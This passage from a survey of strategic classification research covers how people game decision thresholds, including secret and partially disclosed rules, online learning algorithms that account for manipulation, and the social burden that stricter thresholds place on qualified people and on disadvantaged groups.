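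Even very small mistakes matter in this model. If people are equally likely to aim just below 55 and just above it, half of the qualified people who need to move fall short. The error rate at a threshold of 55 then rises from zero to 9.6%, the same as if only half the population responded. This assumes that people don't allow for their own imprecision. An applicant who knew the estimate was rough would probably aim a little higher.

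### Biased responses

Psychological biases push people away from the best response in predictable directions. *Beyond Rational Illusion* builds three of them into an agent's decision, using prospect theory, a model of how people judge risky choices. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against what they already expect, and overrate small chances while underrating large ones. The benefit of a move that costs $c$ is

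$$w(p)\,(1-r)^{\alpha} - \kappa\, w(1-p)\, r^{\beta} - \kappa\lambda c^{\beta}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of acceptance after the move, and $r$ is the person's rough idea of their chance beforehand. The function $w$ distorts probabilities, $\kappa$ is the extra weight on losses, $\lambda$ scales the cost, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ make people less sensitive to each further gain or loss. With the parameter values in the experiments, a 5% chance feels like 11% and an 80% chance feels like 68%.

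Losses count 2.25 times as much as gains in these experiments, and that alone can shrink a budget considerably. With $\lambda = 1$, someone who expects no chance of acceptance but could make it certain will make an effort worth only about 0.31 of the value of acceptance, so a budget of 5 points becomes about 1.6. A threshold of 55 would then reject qualified people with scores from 50 to about 53.4 if everyone below it behaved this way. Probability distortion can instead make people move further than a rational person would. A rule that does not allow for this accepts some unqualified people, which *Beyond Rational Illusion* calls under-defense.

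The experiments compared a classifier trained on biased responses with one trained on rational responses, using five public datasets and a synthetic one. When the simulated agents were biased, training on biased responses raised accuracy by 9.1 to 12.9 percentage points. When 20% of the agents were rational, the gain was 4.4 to 8.6 points. When all of them were rational, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.0. Leaving any one of the three biases out of the training lowered accuracy by only 1.1 to 1.5 points, so the model of behaviour needn't be exact.

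The agents in these tests had the kinds of bias that the classifier was trained to expect, so the gains show the value of knowing people's biases, not that people have them. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) provide some evidence from real people in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*. In their model, people misjudge how much weight a classifier gives each feature, and put too much effort into some and too little into others. Their user studies support the idea that people respond to algorithms with such biases. Misdirected effort can help the decision-maker when unqualified people waste their effort, but it can do harm when qualified people fail to reach a threshold that assumes they will direct their effort well.

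### Keeping the threshold secret

If the decision-maker keeps the threshold secret, people can't aim for it. If they then stay where they are, the decision-maker can use the plain threshold of 50 and get every decision right without knowing anyone's budget.

The usual objection to keeping a rule secret is that people find out. In Germany, campaigners collected data from the public to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that expects this, so it raises its threshold as if everyone knew the rule, but still keeps the rule secret. Its customers estimate the rule from other people's features and the decisions those people received, then respond to their estimate. The "price of opacity" is the firm's error rate with the rule secret minus its error rate if it had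 published the same rule.

In the normal example with a threshold of 55, suppose everyone thinks the threshold is 54.9. All the qualified people between 50 and 54.9 move to 54.9, and the firm rejects them, along with those just above 54.9, who stay where they are. The error rate is 19.1%, the same as if nobody had moved. If everyone thinks the threshold is 55.1, only the qualified people between 50 and 50.1 wrongly stay where they are, and the error rate is 0.4%. A slightly wrong estimate of the threshold can therefore be almost harmless or as bad as no estimate, depending on whether it is too high or too low.

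This explains a result in a simulation by Ghalme and colleagues. Scores had a standard normal distribution, people above the mean were qualified, and the budget was two standard deviations. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when people saw only a few examples. It fell as they saw more but levelled off at about 30 points with roughly 100 examples, even though their estimates of the threshold were very accurate by then.

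Secrecy can also improve accuracy. Anyone able to reach a threshold is accepted if they know where it is, so hiding it can turn acceptances into rejections but never the reverse. Secrecy therefore raises accuracy if most of the people it excludes are unqualified, and lowers it if most are qualified. With a threshold of 50, it can exclude only unqualified people, because everyone who is qualified already passes. With a threshold of 55, it excludes only qualified people if everyone has a budget of 5. Raising the threshold and hiding it each work alone, but a firm that does both may lose more than it gains.

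Ghalme and colleagues use the same fact to give a condition that a firm could check without knowing which of the people it shuts out are qualified. Secrecy lowers accuracy if the people shut out make up a share of the population more than twice the error rate of the published rule. That error rate includes the unqualified people whom the published rule accepts, so fewer than half of the people shut out can be unqualified. Secrecy can help when the published rule accepts many unqualified people. In a simulation with two overlapping groups, they found that secrecy improved accuracy however many examples people saw.

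Their main experiment used 20,222 loan requests on Prosper, an American platform where individuals lend to each other. They labelled a request good if Prosper's own credit grade was B or better, and simulated how borrowers would change six features, such as available credit. When borrowers knew the rule, the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on unmanipulated data, which was 84% accurate. Hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers saw few examples, and by about 4 when they saw 4,096. With few examples, hiding the rule caused roughly half of the qualified borrowers to be wrongly rejected.

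Some borrowers would have done better to change nothing. In a part of the experiment based on the platform's social network, one borrower would have got a loan with her original features. But nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused. Borrowers with few contacts are more likely to make such mistakes.

If a firm knew exactly how people would misjudge its rule, it could account for their errors, and Ghalme and colleagues prove that it could learn a good classifier from examples. Publishing the rule is a simpler way to know what people are responding to.

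### Announcing part of the rule

Institutions often disclose only part of their decision rule. A technology firm may tell candidates which topics interviews will cover, and a lender may say that it ignores collateral. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) model such announcements in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*. Applicants start with beliefs about how likely each possible rule is. The decision-maker announces a set of rules that must include the real one, and applicants rule out the rest. They then make the move that maximizes their believed chance of acceptance minus the cost of the move.

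Suppose the true cut-off is 50, each point costs 0.2 and the real threshold is 52. Publishing 52 would let in unqualified people who start between 47 and 50. The decision-maker instead announces only that the threshold is between 51 and 55, and applicants think every value in that range is equally likely. Each point within the range raises their chance by 0.25 and costs 0.2, so anyone who moves goes all the way to 55. This is worthwhile only for people above 50, so every decision is right. An announcement can therefore correct a threshold that is too low, and only the top of the announced range matters.

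If applicants instead think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a wider range, from 46 to 54, each point raises their chance by only 0.125 and costs 0.2, so nobody moves. A threshold of 50 then classifies everyone correctly, and qualified people pass without having to raise their scores. This is the strongest case for secrecy, but it requires beliefs spread over a range at least as wide as the budget. Ghalme and colleagues assume that applicants compare results, which will narrow that range.

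For other beliefs, finding the best announcement can be NP-hard. The decision-maker influences how likely the real threshold seems by leaving false ones in the announced set. Choosing false ones whose probabilities add up to the right total is a well-known hard problem. Cohen and colleagues give a fast algorithm for the case when applicants consider every threshold on a list equally likely.

They also prove two results that hold for any beliefs, as long as the threshold is not below the true cut-off. Publishing the exact threshold minimizes wrong rejections, and saying nothing never leads to more wrong acceptances than publishing it. A lender that mainly fears bad loans therefore has more reason to withhold information than a college that mainly fears turning away good students. But a partial announcement can lead to fewer wrong acceptances than either saying nothing or publishing the exact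 threshold.

Partial disclosure can help even when scores have a maximum, which limits how high the threshold can be set. In one of their examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people are qualified from 1.9 up, and the budget is 1. The best published threshold is 2, but it classifies only 55% of people correctly because everyone above 1 can reach it. Suppose instead that applicants know only that the threshold is 1.8 or 2, and think 1.8 is nine times as likely. Unqualified people below 1.8 move no further than 1.8, since the last 0.2 would raise their chance of acceptance by only 0.1. Those already between 1.8 and 1.9 stay where they are for the same reason. Qualified people are less than 0.1 from 2, so they move up to it, and a threshold of 2 then classifies everyone correctly.

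The unqualified applicants in this example spend up to 0.9 to reach a score that the decision-maker always rejects. This approach works only while applicants believe that 1.8 will probably be enough, and each year's rejections give the next year's applicants a reason to doubt it.

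## Learning from data that has already been manipulated

Most of the methods so far need data on agents' original features, such as records of past pupils whose parents had no reason to buy books. Once a school has published a rule, its application forms show only what people chose to report in response. People would have made different choices under a different rule, so the forms do not show directly how well that rule would have worked.

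A school could recover the original features by admitting everybody for a year, because nobody would then need to buy books. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) notes that this works when agents are random draws from one population. But it is expensive, and the records are misleading if later applicants differ from earlier ones. Much of the research therefore considers a decision-maker who has to learn while making real decisions about agents who may arrive in any order.

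In each round, the decision-maker publishes a rule and one agent responds to it. The decision-maker accepts or rejects the agent based on the reported features, learns whether the agent was really qualified, and can change the rule before the next agent arrives. This setup fits a spam filter better than a university, which cannot publish a new rule for every applicant. It also fits some lenders poorly, because they never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

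Researchers commonly measure success in two ways. A mistake bound limits the number of wrong decisions a method can make, whichever agents arrive and in whatever order. It is useful when some available rule would get every decision right. When no rule would, researchers use regret, which is the number of mistakes the decision-maker makes minus the number that the best single rule would have made over the same rounds. A method learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than the number of agents, because the average regret per agent then shrinks towards zero.

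### A method that never settles

The perceptron is an algorithm for learning a linear classifier. In its basic form, it starts with all weights at zero and accepts an agent when the weighted sum of the agent's features is at least zero. After wrongly accepting an agent, it subtracts the agent's features from the weights, and after wrongly rejecting one, it adds them. Suppose some line through the origin separates qualified from unqualified agents, every agent is at least $\gamma$ from that line, and no agent is further than $R$ from the origin. If nobody manipulates, the perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes.

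*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) shows that this guarantee disappears when agents respond. In its example, the budget is 0.5. An unqualified agent at (−1, 0) arrives first, and the perceptron wrongly accepts it and sets the weights to (1, 0). Two other agents then take turns arriving.

| Weights | Next agent | Response | Decision | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
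| (1, 0) | qualified, at (0, −1) | stays | accepts, correctly | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | unqualified, at (−0.5, −1) | moves to (0, −1) | accepts, wrongly | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | qualified, at (0, −1) | stays, because the line is 0.71 away | rejects, wrongly | (1, 0) |

The last two rows then repeat forever, and every decision in them is wrong. Yet the weights (1, 0.5) would classify all three agents correctly, because the qualified agent is 0.45 from the decision line they define and can reach it, while the unqualified agents are too far away at 0.89.

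The same thing happens with a single score. Suppose a qualified agent has a score of 1, two unqualified agents have scores of −1 and 0.5, and the budget is again 0.5. The usual perceptron for learning a threshold alternates between a threshold of 1, which the agent at 0.5 can reach, and rejecting everyone, even though any threshold above 1 and up to 1.5 would classify all three agents correctly.

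### Undoing the move

Ahmadi and colleagues make two changes to the perceptron. First, they raise the threshold by the budget $B$, as described earlier for distance costs, so that the rule accepts when $w \cdot x \ge B\|w\|$.

They also change what the algorithm learns from an agent whom it wrongly accepted exactly at the threshold. Such an agent has probably moved there. The decision-maker knows the direction of the move, which is straight towards the boundary, but not its length, which could be anything up to $B$. The algorithm assumes the full length and subtracts the features

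$$\tilde{x} = x - B\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

If the agent moved less than $B$, the adjustment places it further back than where it started. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the adjusted point is still on the unqualified side of the correct line, at least $\gamma$ from it, so this does no harm. Wrongly rejected agents need no adjustment, since an agent who ends up rejected had no reason to move.

With these changes, the algorithm makes at most

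$$\left(\frac{R + B}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

mistakes. To see why, scale the correct weights $w^*$ so that their length is $1/\gamma$. Each mistake raises $w \cdot w^*$ by at least 1, and raises the squared length of $w$ by at most $(R+B)^2$. After $M$ mistakes, $w \cdot w^*$ is therefore at least $M$, but it cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, which is at most $(R+B)\sqrt{M}/\gamma$. Solving for $M$ gives the bound. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that $B$ is no larger than $R$, so manipulation at most quadruples the ordinary limit.

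The new algorithm makes only one mistake on the three agents above. After that mistake, its weights are (1, 0), and it accepts agents whose first feature is at least 0.5. The qualified agent moves from (0, −1) to (0.5, −1) and is accepted, while the unqualified agents are too far away to reach the threshold.

The method also works if agents' budgets differ by at most $\gamma/2$. If each feature has its own cost of change, the bound for a modified version also grows with the number of features. Ahmadi and colleagues give another version that learns an unknown budget from the reports as it runs. An agent with a budget of $B$ would never stop just short of a threshold within reach, so anyone who reports features less than $B$ short of the threshold shows that the assumed budget is too high.

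The algorithm's main weakness is its assumption that a straight line perfectly separates the original agents. Ahmadi and colleagues give examples where it fails without this assumption, and they leave the problem open.

### Learning only from rejected agents

*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) deals with this problem and with the cost of finding out who is qualified, which in hiring may require a careful review of each candidate. Its algorithm requests reviews only of rejected agents whose features point in a direction close to the boundary. These agents are informative, and because they were rejected, their reported features are their original ones. When a review finds that such an agent was qualified, the algorithm turns the boundary to correct the mistake. As its estimate improves, it narrows the range of directions in which it requests reviews.

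The learner can ignore the agents it accepts because, in the model, the original features are spread evenly over a ball and the correct boundary runs through its centre. Every wrongly accepted agent therefore has a wrongly rejected counterpart on the opposite side, which carries the same information about where the boundary should be.

Let $d$ be the number of features and $\varepsilon$ the share of agents that the final rule may classify differently from the best line. The number of reviews grows roughly as $d \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and so does the number of mistakes beyond those the best line would make. Cutting $\varepsilon$ from 1% to 0.01% therefore only about doubles the number of reviews, but the algorithm needs roughly 200 times as many applicants to find enough informative ones.

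The guarantee allows some labels to contradict the best line, but their share must be well below $\varepsilon$, and the limit tightens slowly as features are added. With ten features and a 5% chance of failure, and ignoring constant factors, an employer who wants to be within 1% of the best line can have contradictory labels for only about 0.15% of candidates. The algorithm also needs to know the cost of manipulation. Balcan and Beyhaghi say the features need not be spread exactly evenly, but the number of agents in different directions from the centre can differ only by a limited factor.

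### Judging rules by the data they produced

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove that a learner can be led to the wrong rule, however long it learns, if it keeps moving towards the rule that would have made the fewest mistakes on the features reported so far. Many standard learning algorithms do this in some form.

They compare two kinds of regret. Write $h_t$ for the rule in round $t$, $r_t(h)$ for what the agent in that round would report under rule $h$, and $\ell$ for a loss of 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one. External regret takes the reports as they were:

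$$\sum_t \ell(h_t, r_t(h_t)) - \min_h \sum_t \ell(h, r_t(h_t)).$$

Stackelberg regret lets agents respond to the alternative rule as well:

$$\sum_t \ell(h_t, r_t(h_t)) - \min_h \sum_t \ell(h, r_t(h)).$$

The regret defined at the start of this section is Stackelberg regret, which is the one that matters for strategic accuracy. According to the theorem, in some settings, if a method's external regret per agent shrinks to zero, its Stackelberg regret grows in proportion to the number of agents, and vice versa.

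The proof uses four kinds of agent with two features and a budget of 0.1. The decision-maker can choose only rule A, which accepts when $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, or rule B, which accepts when $x_2 \le 0.5x_1 + 0.25$.

| Original features | Share | Qualified | Under rule A | Under rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5) | 5% | no | moves and gets in | moves and gets in |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 15% | no | gets in without moving | moves and gets in |
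| (0.8, 0.9) | 5% | yes | gets in without moving | cannot reach the line |
| (0.65, 0.3) | 75% | yes | moves and gets in | gets in without moving |

Rule A misclassifies 20% of agents and rule B misclassifies 25%, so rule A is more accurate once agents have responded. The next table shows how well each rule classifies the reports that agents make in response to each rule.

| | Reports made under rule A | Reports made under rule B |
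|---|---|---|
| Rule A's mistakes | 20% | 90% |
| Rule B's mistakes | 5% | 25% |

A decision-maker who uses rule A and looks back at the reports will conclude that rule B would have cut mistakes from 20% to 5%. After the switch, mistakes rise to 25%. Rule A now looks very inaccurate on the new reports, because the largest group no longer has a reason to move and falls just short of rule A's line. The decision-maker stays with rule B, the worse rule, and its Stackelberg regret grows by 5 mistakes per 100 agents. Keeping rule A would have meant an external regret of 15 per 100.

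The example depends on having only two rules to choose from. A straight line separates the original agents with a margin, so if every line were allowed, one with a raised threshold would make no mistakes. A decision-maker who used it would have zero regret of both kinds.

For a single published threshold, the conflict depends on whether everybody responds. In the earlier normal example, with a true cut-off of 50 and a budget of 5, a threshold of 55 makes no mistakes if everybody responds, so it has no regret of either kind. Low external regret is still a poor guide, because any threshold from 52.5 to 55 looks like the best available when judged by the reports it produces, yet the error at 52.5 is 9.9%.

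Now suppose that a random 10% of people never respond, as in the earlier example where yearly updates never settled. The best threshold is still 55, which wrongly rejects the 1.9% of people who are qualified non-responders between 50 and 55. A threshold of 50 would have made no mistakes on the reports that people submit when the threshold is 55. Keeping 55 therefore means an external regret of 1.9 per 100 people, and any method that avoids this regret has to give up the best threshold.

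The theorem applies to methods that use reports made under an old rule to evaluate a new one. It is not an objection to choosing a threshold from unmanipulated records or from a good estimate of how people respond.

Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm called Grinder to keep Stackelberg regret low. It uses the budget to infer from each report how the agent would have fared under other rules. Suppose that agents can move their scores by up to 5 points in either direction. An agent who reports 60 started between 55 and 65, and would report between 50 and 70 under any other rule. The decision-maker therefore knows how the agent would have fared under any threshold outside that range, and only has to experiment within it. In favourable cases the regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of agents. But it also depends on how finely the reports divide up the possible rules, and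 *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* points out that in bad cases the bound allows a mistake on every agent.

### What can be learned in principle

Good algorithms exist for particular kinds of rule, but manipulation might still make other kinds impossible to learn. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, start with an example where ordinary learning fails even with unlimited unmanipulated records. Half of the agents are unqualified and have feature value 1, and the other half are qualified and have value 2. Every agent can raise their value by one. Any rule that makes no errors on the records accepts 2 and rejects 1, but then the unqualified agents move up to 2 and are accepted, so half the decisions are wrong. Accepting only agents who reach 3 gets every decision right.

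Their remedy is to choose the rule with the fewest errors on the records after working out how each agent would respond to it, as Hardt and colleagues do for separable costs. They prove that, up to a constant factor, no method can succeed with fewer records. The number required depends on the VC dimension, introduced earlier, of the rules after responses. Sundaram and colleagues show that for linear classifiers with $d$ features, this dimension is at most $d + 1$, no higher than without manipulation, if a given move costs the same from every starting point. If the cost of a move depends on the starting point, the dimension can be infinite even with two features, and then no number of records is enough to guarantee a good rule.

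For features that are not numbers, researchers describe the possible moves with a manipulation graph. Each node is a combination of features, called a state, and an arrow from one state to another means that an agent can move from the first to the second. The degree of the graph, $k$, is the largest number of arrows that leave any state. In the 1-to-100 example with a budget of two, every score has arrows to the next two, so $k$ is 2.

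Cohen and colleagues prove that whenever $k$ is finite, any set of rules that is learnable without manipulation is still learnable with it, but learning takes about $\log k$ times as many records. If $k$ is unlimited, even very simple sets of rules can become unlearnable. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) uses a different measure of loss, motivated partly by the burden on qualified people. Under that measure, every set of rules with a finite VC dimension is learnable, but the learner may have to publish a rule from outside the set.

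These results concern records from a random sample. Learning is harder when agents arrive one at a time, possibly in the worst order. If nobody manipulates and one rule on a known list is always right, a method called halving learns quickly. It accepts an agent if most of the remaining rules would, and after each mistake it discards the rules that were wrong, which are at least half of those left. With 1,000 rules, it makes fewer than ten mistakes.

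Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, show that manipulation can make halving fail every time. Suppose that there are ten certificates, that an applicant with none can obtain any one of them, and that each of ten candidate rules accepts only people with a different certificate. The majority vote then rejects applicants whichever certificate they hold, so a qualified applicant without one has no reason to get one and is wrongly rejected. But each of the ten rules would have been right if the school had published it, because the applicant would have obtained the certificate it required. Halving therefore can't discard any rule, and it makes the same mistake with the next such applicant.

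Their solution is to accept a state if at least $1/(k+2)$ of the remaining rules accept it. In the example, this threshold is 1/12, so the method accepts all ten certificates and the applicant gets in. When the method wrongly accepts an agent, it can discard every rule that accepts the reported state, which is at least $1/(k+2)$ of the remaining rules. When it wrongly rejects an agent, the agent has not moved, so each of the up to $k+1$ states that the agent could have reported is accepted by fewer than $1/(k+2)$ of the rules. At least $1/(k+2)$ of the rules therefore accept none of these states, and the method can discard those rules.

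If there are $N$ rules and one of them is always right, the method makes at most $(k+2)\ln N$ mistakes. In the 1-to-100 example with 100 possible thresholds, that is at most 18 mistakes, regardless of how many agents arrive. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that in some cases every deterministic method makes at least $k - 1$ mistakes.

When the list of rules is infinite, the Littlestone dimension replaces $\ln N$. It is the smallest number of mistakes that any method can guarantee when one rule is always right and nobody manipulates. For thresholds on a scale from 1 to 100, it is 6, because an opponent can always choose the next agent from the middle of the range still in doubt. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) extends it to manipulation graphs.

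Cohen and colleagues show that the number of mistakes depends heavily on when the decision-maker sees the agents' original features. Let $L$ be the Littlestone dimension and $k$ the number of moves available to each agent. If the decision-maker sees each agent's original features before publishing the rule for that agent, the number of mistakes grows roughly as $L \log k$. A college that already has applicants' grades from an earlier year may be in this position. If the decision-maker must publish the rule first, the number grows roughly as $Lk$, even if it learns the original features afterwards. When $k$ is 100, $\log k$ is about 5.

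### Choosing the rule at random

These bounds allow for an opponent who picks each agent to cause as many mistakes as possible. The opponent can predict a deterministic method's next rule exactly. The decision-maker can prevent this by drawing each rule at random, so that the opponent knows only the probabilities.

The decision-maker must then choose whether to show the agent the drawn rule before the agent responds. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang give examples in which a decision-maker who hides the draw makes at least $k/4$ times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule. If agents see the draw first, regret per agent can shrink to zero. Hidden draws improved accuracy in the earlier coin-toss example because they discouraged manipulation in a known population, but here the decision-maker still has to learn about the population.

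Showing agents the randomly drawn rule helps because the decision-maker can occasionally draw a rule that accepts everybody. An agent who sees this rule has no reason to change their features, so the decision-maker learns the agent's original features and can work out how every other rule would have performed. For $T$ agents and $N$ rules, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang used this idea to keep regret on the order of $T^{3/4}(\ln(TN))^{1/4}$, even if the opponent adapts to earlier rounds.

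In February 2026, *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* reduced this to the order of $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. This matches the best possible rate when nobody manipulates, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constant factors, the old formula gives a regret of about 67,000 mistakes for a million agents and 1,000 rules, and the new one gives about 2,600.

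The improvement comes from also learning from rejections, since rejected agents have not moved either. The new algorithm weights each rule by how well it has done and draws rules in proportion to their weights. It updates the weights whenever it rejects an agent or draws the rule that accepts everybody. Rejections supply much of the information, so it needs to accept everybody only about 2,600 times in the example. That could still be too many for a bank, which would be lending to someone without any check each time.

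A decision-maker does worse when the list of rules doesn't include accepting everybody. The paper proves that in some cases the regret is then at least of order $\sqrt{T\ln N} + N$ when $T$ is large. The extra $N$ comes from a case where each of the $N$ rules accepts one state, and the same unqualified agent arrives every time and can reach all of these states except one. Each time the decision-maker picks a rule whose state the agent can reach, it accepts the agent and eliminates only that rule.

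The paper also shows that when some rule is always right, randomising helps only at first. During that period, the number of mistakes grows no faster than about $\sqrt{TL \ln k}$, where $T$ is the number of agents, $L$ is the Littlestone dimension and $k$ is the number of possible moves. After more than about $Lk^2$ agents, a randomised method makes at least on the order of $Lk$ mistakes in the worst case, as a deterministic one does. For $L = 6$ and $k = 100$, this happens after about 60,000 agents.

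All of these algorithms need to know which moves agents can make. Earlier work cited in the paper shows that, without this knowledge, the number of mistakes may have to grow in proportion to the number of rules instead of its logarithm. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the decision-maker sees the original features first and has a list of possible manipulation graphs that includes the true one. The number of mistakes then increases by only about the logarithm of the list's length.

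## What a higher threshold costs qualified people

Strategic accuracy doesn't count what qualified people give up to be accepted. To reach the threshold of 52 in the 1-to-100 example, the person at 50 gives up two thirds of the value of acceptance and the person at 51 gives up one third. If nobody could manipulate, a threshold of 50 would accept both of them without either giving up anything.

### Two ways to count the cost

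Braverman and Garg define the cost of strategy of a rule $f$ as what qualified people actually spend in response to it, averaged over the whole population:

$$C(f) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,h(x)\,c(x, \Delta_f(x)).$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the share of people with score $x$, $h(x)$ is the probability that someone with that score is qualified, and $\Delta_f(x)$ is the best response. With a threshold of 52, two people out of 100 incur a total cost of 1, so the cost of strategy is 0.01.

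Milli and colleagues use social burden, the average over qualified people of the lowest cost at which each could get in:

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' : f(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\Big|\; y = 1\Big].$$

With a threshold of 52, this is 1 divided by 51, the number of qualified people, or about 0.02. The two measures differ here only because they average over different numbers of people.

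The cost of strategy and social burden differ much more when some qualified people give up. With a threshold of 60, the people at 58 and 59 move up, again at a total cost of 1, so the cost of strategy is still 0.01. The people from 50 to 57 stay where they are and are rejected. Social burden includes the costs these eight people would have needed to bear to be accepted, so it rises to 0.36.

The measures can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the threshold is 52 and each step costs 0.6 instead of one third. The person at 50 would now need to spend 1.2 to get in, and gives up. The cost of strategy falls from 1 to 0.6 because this qualified person no longer spends anything, but the total that qualified people would need to spend to get in rises to 1.8.

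Milli and colleagues prefer social burden to a measure of actual spending because social burden makes sense however people behave, while the other measure depends on predicting their responses correctly. They leave out unqualified people because being accepted can harm them, as when a bank lends to someone who will default. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) applies the same lowest cost of qualifying to rules that decide who receives a treatment, and calls it "access burden". Its example is credit-building. A person gets the treatment if their access burden is at most 1, so the same number determines whether they get in and what it costs them. The burden is infinite for someone with no feasible way to qualify.

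### Why more accuracy means more burden

Milli and colleagues assume that a person can move for free to a score with a lower probability of being qualified, and that moving to a score with a higher probability costs more the further the person goes. As with separable costs, they then need to consider only thresholds on that probability, because any other rule has the same strategic accuracy and social burden as one of these thresholds.

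As described earlier, strategic accuracy rises with the threshold to a peak and then falls, and the peak is never below the non-strategic optimum. Social burden never falls as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold removes ways of getting in and adds none. If two thresholds differ in accuracy, at least one person who can get in under the lower one cannot get in under the higher one, so that person's burden is greater under the higher one. The model gives everybody some chance of being qualified, so the average burden among qualified people rises too. Any threshold that is more accurate than the non-strategic optimum is above it and therefore imposes a higher social burden.

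The table shows this for the earlier normal example, with a true cut-off of 50 and a cost of 0.2 per point.

| Threshold | Errors if everybody responds | Cost of strategy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 52.5 | 9.9% | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 55 | 0% | 0.098 | 0.195 |
| 60 | 19.1% | 0.080 | 0.737 |

Each extra point on the threshold adds 0.2 to the burden of every qualified person already below it. Few qualified people are below a threshold just above 50, so the burden rises slowly at first. Raising the threshold from 50 to 52.5 cuts error by 9.2 percentage points and adds 0.05 to the burden. Raising it from 52.5 to 55 cuts error by another 9.9 percentage points but adds nearly three times as much burden. Beyond 55 both error and burden rise, so no institution that cares about either would set the threshold higher.

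### Choosing a threshold in between

Any threshold from 50 to 55 can be justified in this example, depending on how much weight the costs to qualified people get. If the institution adds its error rate to the cost of strategy and weights them equally, 55 is still the best threshold. It stops being the best once the cost of strategy gets about 4% more weight than errors, and if that cost gets twice the weight, the best threshold is about 52.4. With equal weights, the randomised rule described earlier does better than any of these thresholds, because its error rate is 5.0% and it gives nobody a reason to spend anything.

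Milli and colleagues argue that most institutions should choose a point inside the range, and give cases where either end is a poor choice. After a natural disaster, the people most in need of aid may find it very hard to change how they appear in the data, so a strict rule could exclude them. But a rule that ignores manipulation would waste scarce aid on people who game it. In university admissions, a standardised test can cost applicants hundreds of dollars, so a university may reasonably drop the test if it adds little accuracy.

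People may also take time to learn how a rule works. Self-published romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. If people learn gradually, an institution could start near the non-strategic optimum and raise its threshold as knowledge spreads.

The paper also argues from Nash equilibria, which are thresholds the institution would not want to change after seeing how people responded. Under mild conditions, these thresholds form a range whose upper end is the strategic optimum. In the normal example they run from 52.5 to 55, and the burden at the lower end is about a quarter of that at the upper end. But the error at the lower end is 9.9%, and Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that no threshold is stable if some people never respond.

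The theorem depends on its assumptions about costs. Hu and colleagues object that a student can raise an SAT score with a preparation course but can't change last year's grades, and can't trade a worse record of extracurricular activities for a higher test score. If features differ in this way, a rule's burden depends on both how strict it is and which features it uses.

Hikri and Rosenfeld found such variation in models trained on real data with several features. Burden tended to be highest at moderate accuracy and was consistently lower for the most accurate models. Models with similar accuracy often had very different burdens. An institution may therefore be able to reduce the burden without losing accuracy by choosing a different rule. In the example from Shen and colleagues, two classifiers were perfect, but one of them required nobody to manipulate.

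### Unequal burdens between groups

An average can hide large differences between groups. Milli and colleagues define the social gap as the social burden of a disadvantaged group minus that of an advantaged one. They warn that qualified people in the disadvantaged group may decide not to apply, and that those who get in may still be paying for it afterwards, for instance through student loans.

A gap can arise because qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. Suppose an employer counts grammatical errors in job applications as a sign of carelessness. Careful applicants who are not native speakers will make more errors than careful native speakers, and will look less qualified than they are. If each point costs $\alpha$ and scores start at 0, the gap at threshold $t$ is

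$$\mathcal{G}(t) = \alpha \int_0^t \big(F_b(x) - F_a(x)\big)\,dx,$$

where $F_b(x)$ and $F_a(x)$ are the shares of qualified people with scores below $x$ in the disadvantaged and advantaged groups. Raising the threshold by one point adds $\alpha$ to the burden of every qualified person below it. If the disadvantaged group has more such people at every score, the gap grows with each increase.

Two groups with identical scores can also have a gap in burden if one finds it harder to change its scores. If every change in score costs the disadvantaged group $\kappa$ times as much, its burden is $\kappa$ times as large, so the gap is $\kappa - 1$ times the advantaged group's burden. If the table above describes the advantaged group and $\kappa$ is 1.5, raising the threshold from 52.5 to 55 widens the gap from 0.025 to 0.098.

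Such differences in burden can exist even when everyone faces the same price or rule. Hu and colleagues point out that the same fee is a greater sacrifice for a poorer family. Milli and colleagues cite universities that let new parents of either sex pause the countdown to a tenure decision. The gap between men's and women's tenure rates then widened, and the suggested explanation is that men got more research done during the pause.

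A common fairness standard doesn't solve this problem. It requires a rule to accept the same share of qualified people in each group, but *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that the gap in burden between groups can still be large. If a rule rejects 10% of the qualified people in each group, the rejected people in one group might be one point short of the threshold while those in the other are 20 points short.

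The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. If the measure is the average payoff of qualified people after they respond, the disadvantaged group is still never better off, but the gap does not always grow with the threshold, because a person who gives up gets a payoff of zero no matter how high the threshold rises.

### A subsidy that makes both groups worse off

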